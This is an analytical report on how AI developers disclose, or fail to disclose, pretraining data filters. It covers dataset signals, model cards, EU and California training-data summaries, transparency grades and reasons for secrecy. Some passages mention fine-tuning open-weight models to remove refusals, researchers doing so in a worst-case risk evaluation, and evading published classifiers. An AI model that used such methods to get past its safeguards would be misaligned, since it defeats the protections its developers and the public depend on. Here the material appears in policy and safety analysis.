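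RedPajama-V2, a dataset from Together AI, leaves the choice of cutoffs to its users. *RedPajama* (2024) explains that each document comes with quality signals, including measurements used in the C4, Gopher and RefinedWeb filters. Together AI's *RedPajama Data v2* provides sample code that uses these signals to check whether a document passes the Gopher rules. A user can try another cutoff by changing a number in the code, without scoring the 30 trillion tokens again.

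Together AI's *FAQ* (2024) describes the dataset as designed for high recall rather than precision, so that users can find a good selection by experiment. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* relied on this when it ranked the dataset with its own classifiers and tested a wide range of cutoffs.

This approach lets users move the cutoff on a signal, but if they disagree with what the signal measures, they have to build another one. They also have to publish the cutoffs they choose, or their datasets will be no easier to reproduce than anyone else's.

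### What the large labs publish

AI companies usually release a model card or system card with a new model, describing how they built and tested it. The parts about filtering tend to be short. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which explains that the data went through a processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering and preprocessing in a paragraph without figures. Google DeepMind's card for a later model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash instead.

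The companies also fill in an EU form about their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) list a few more kinds of filter. The table covers these forms and the training data sections of the cards, including OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Document | Description of filtering | Cutoff | Retention rate | Error rate |
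|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 card | Deduplication and classification | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5 EU summary | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking of illegal content | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra card | A processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra EU summary | Quality and safety filters; for illegal content, possibly keyword rules, matching against known files and classifiers | No | No | No |
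| gpt-oss card | Filters for weapons-related text, reused from GPT-4o | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro card | A general description of filtering and preprocessing | No | No | No |

When a company describes its filtering only vaguely, an outsider can't tell a carefully tuned filter from one that removes almost nothing, because both would fit the description. The company may still filter carefully, and OpenAI or Google may have tested dozens of cutoffs.

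### The filter in gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models are a useful case because OpenAI released their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. OpenAI explains in the card that attackers could fine-tune such a model to get around its refusals, and that the company couldn't revoke their access. So what the model learned in pretraining matters more than it does for a model OpenAI runs on its own servers.

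The card describes the filter as the one that OpenAI had used for GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that OpenAI used its Moderation API, a service for detecting harmful text, and other safety classifiers to remove material including hateful content, violence and information about weapons. It adds that most effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. The passage doesn't give a cutoff for the filter.

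Reusing a filter doesn't guarantee the same result, either. GPT-4o's pretraining data ran to October 2023, while gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a stronger focus on science and code. OpenAI's filter may therefore have removed a different share of each model's data, even at the same filtering cutoff. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* removed different shares of the data in its two training stages.

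*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose training data had not been cut this way. They first trained both models to stop refusing harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models knew. The two did about equally well on general tests, and gpt-oss did no worse on biology than those results would predict, so the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

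This result doesn't show that the weapons filter failed. The comparison was meant to test the effect of halving the biology data, and the two models may differ in many other ways. A model can also still learn a lot from half of a dataset, as Roland and colleagues found with a filter that missed half of the data it targeted.

### Experiments and released models

Anthropic has published more about an experimental filter than about the filters in its products. Chen and colleagues trained their own models to test the cutoff of 0.939. In their post, they don't connect it with any released Claude model, so it shouldn't be read as the cutoff for Claude.

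Anthropic's model releases give a small clue about its filtering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also two configurations of one model. A pretraining filter affects what both configurations know, so it can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on filtering alone, but the releases don't show how much weapons-related text it removed, if any.

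Some developers disclose more about quality filters than safety filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes its quality pipeline step by step. Its section on safety filtering names only broad categories, such as "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information, and gives no cutoffs. The developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

### What EU rules ask about filtering

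The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which the Commission describes as a common minimal baseline. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the requirement also covers open-source models, and developers who train a model further after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

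The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* explains that the EU's AI Office can enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Models already on the market when the requirement took effect have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published the gpt-oss card three days after the requirement took effect, so the extension does not apply to gpt-oss.

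In the completed forms for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, most of the template concerns where the data came from. One field is for a general description of measures to remove illegal content, and an optional field is for any other information about data processing. A developer could give a cutoff in the optional field, but OpenAI and Anthropic both marked it as not applicable.

The field about illegal content doesn't cover most of the filters that matter here. Badly written pages and ordinary virology papers are legal, so a developer could fill in the field completely without mentioning its quality filter or its filter for dangerous knowledge.

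Nobody can work out a retention rate from the form either. Developers report the size of their training data as one of three ranges, and both companies ticked the highest range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". A developer that kept 11 trillion tokens out of 12 trillion (92%) would tick the same box as one that kept 11 trillion out of 240 trillion (less than 5%).

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. Developers who sign agree to document in general terms how they processed their training data, but they don't have to include their cutoffs. The code lists filtering that data as one possible safety measure. The documentation is mainly for regulators, so the public may never see it.

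### How well the summaries work

The number of summaries has grown quickly. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five to review, none of them from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by early August, just after enforcement began. By December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but don't, including gpt-oss. The timing suggests that the threat of fines helped.

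The number of missing summaries depends on what counts as a separate model. The lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite among the models without a summary, but Google (2026) published one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and named Flash-Lite as a member. The lab also acknowledges that OpenAI might not need separate summaries for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol if one is based on the other.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method the lab uses to grade the summaries for transparency and usefulness. These are some of the grades, from A+ down to F.

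| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Tencent, Hy3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax, M3 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

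In August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, so the other three in the table are recent additions. The lab's December lists include no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two other leading Chinese labs.

The grades cover the whole form, so they don't measure openness about filtering, and a developer could get a perfect score without disclosing a cutoff. The lab's comments show how vague the answers can be. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is similarly vague, listing measures that its screening "may include". AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* notes that Google's summary for that open model differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

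### California and the Transparency Index

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or processed the data and why. A developer can comply by stating that it filtered the data to improve quality and safety, without disclosing how strict the filter was.

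Voluntary disclosure seems to have declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a Stanford-based survey, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. For example, in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google scored zero on the item about its five largest sources of data from users of its products.

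Part of the fall comes from changes to the survey. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions, made some of the old ones harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. A company that disclosed as much as it did in 2024 could therefore have received a lower score. The survey was also done before enforcement of the EU rules began, so it doesn't count most of the summaries published in 2026.

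### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their filters private. Testing cutoffs takes a lot of computing power (all of FineWeb's experiments took about 80,000 chip-hours), and a competitor could use published results without repeating the tests. A cutoff such as 0.939 wouldn't help a competitor with a different classifier, but a retention rate or a comparison of several cutoffs might. These are also the most useful figures for everyone else. The commercial argument is stronger for quality filters, which can give a company a better model for the same money, than for safety filters, which could benefit the public if other companies used them too.

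Legal risk is another reason. In their March article, Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy about training data to competition and a wish to avoid liability. In its article, AlgeriaTech similarly argues that a vague disclosure is easier to defend in a copyright lawsuit than a specific one. This explains why a company might not want to list the websites it copied, but it is a weaker reason to hide how a filter works, because reporting that a filter removed 3% of documents doesn't reveal whose documents they were.

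Disclosure could also help people get around a filter. A spammer with a copy of a quality classifier could keep rewriting a page until it passed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that this is possible by reversing some of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decisions with changes to style alone. But they could find this weakness because the classifier is public, and developers can now try to fix it.

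If a safety classifier were public, someone could also run it on Common Crawl to find the dangerous documents it was meant to remove. Publishing a safety score for every document, as RedPajama-V2 does with quality signals, would make this even easier. These are good reasons to keep the classifier and its scores private, but they don't apply to most summary figures. Nobody can use a retention rate to find or disguise a document. Error rates are mostly safe to publish too, although a detailed list of the subjects a filter misses could show an attacker where to look.

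### Disclosure to auditors

A company could show the details to an auditor or regulator without publishing them. The EU already has the legal power to require this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand technical documentation and other material from developers, and can fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to make sure their technical documentation is complete and consistent with their public summaries.

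An auditor with access to the data could label a sample of the documents that a filter removed and a sample of those it kept, then publish the error rates without releasing the classifier or any documents. Precision is fairly easy to estimate this way. Recall is harder, because a random sample of the kept documents might contain almost no harmful ones. The auditor could sample more heavily from documents that scored just below the cutoff and correct for this in the estimate.

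An auditor probably couldn't afford to train models as large as the leading ones with other cutoffs, but could ask the developer for results from any such runs it has already done.
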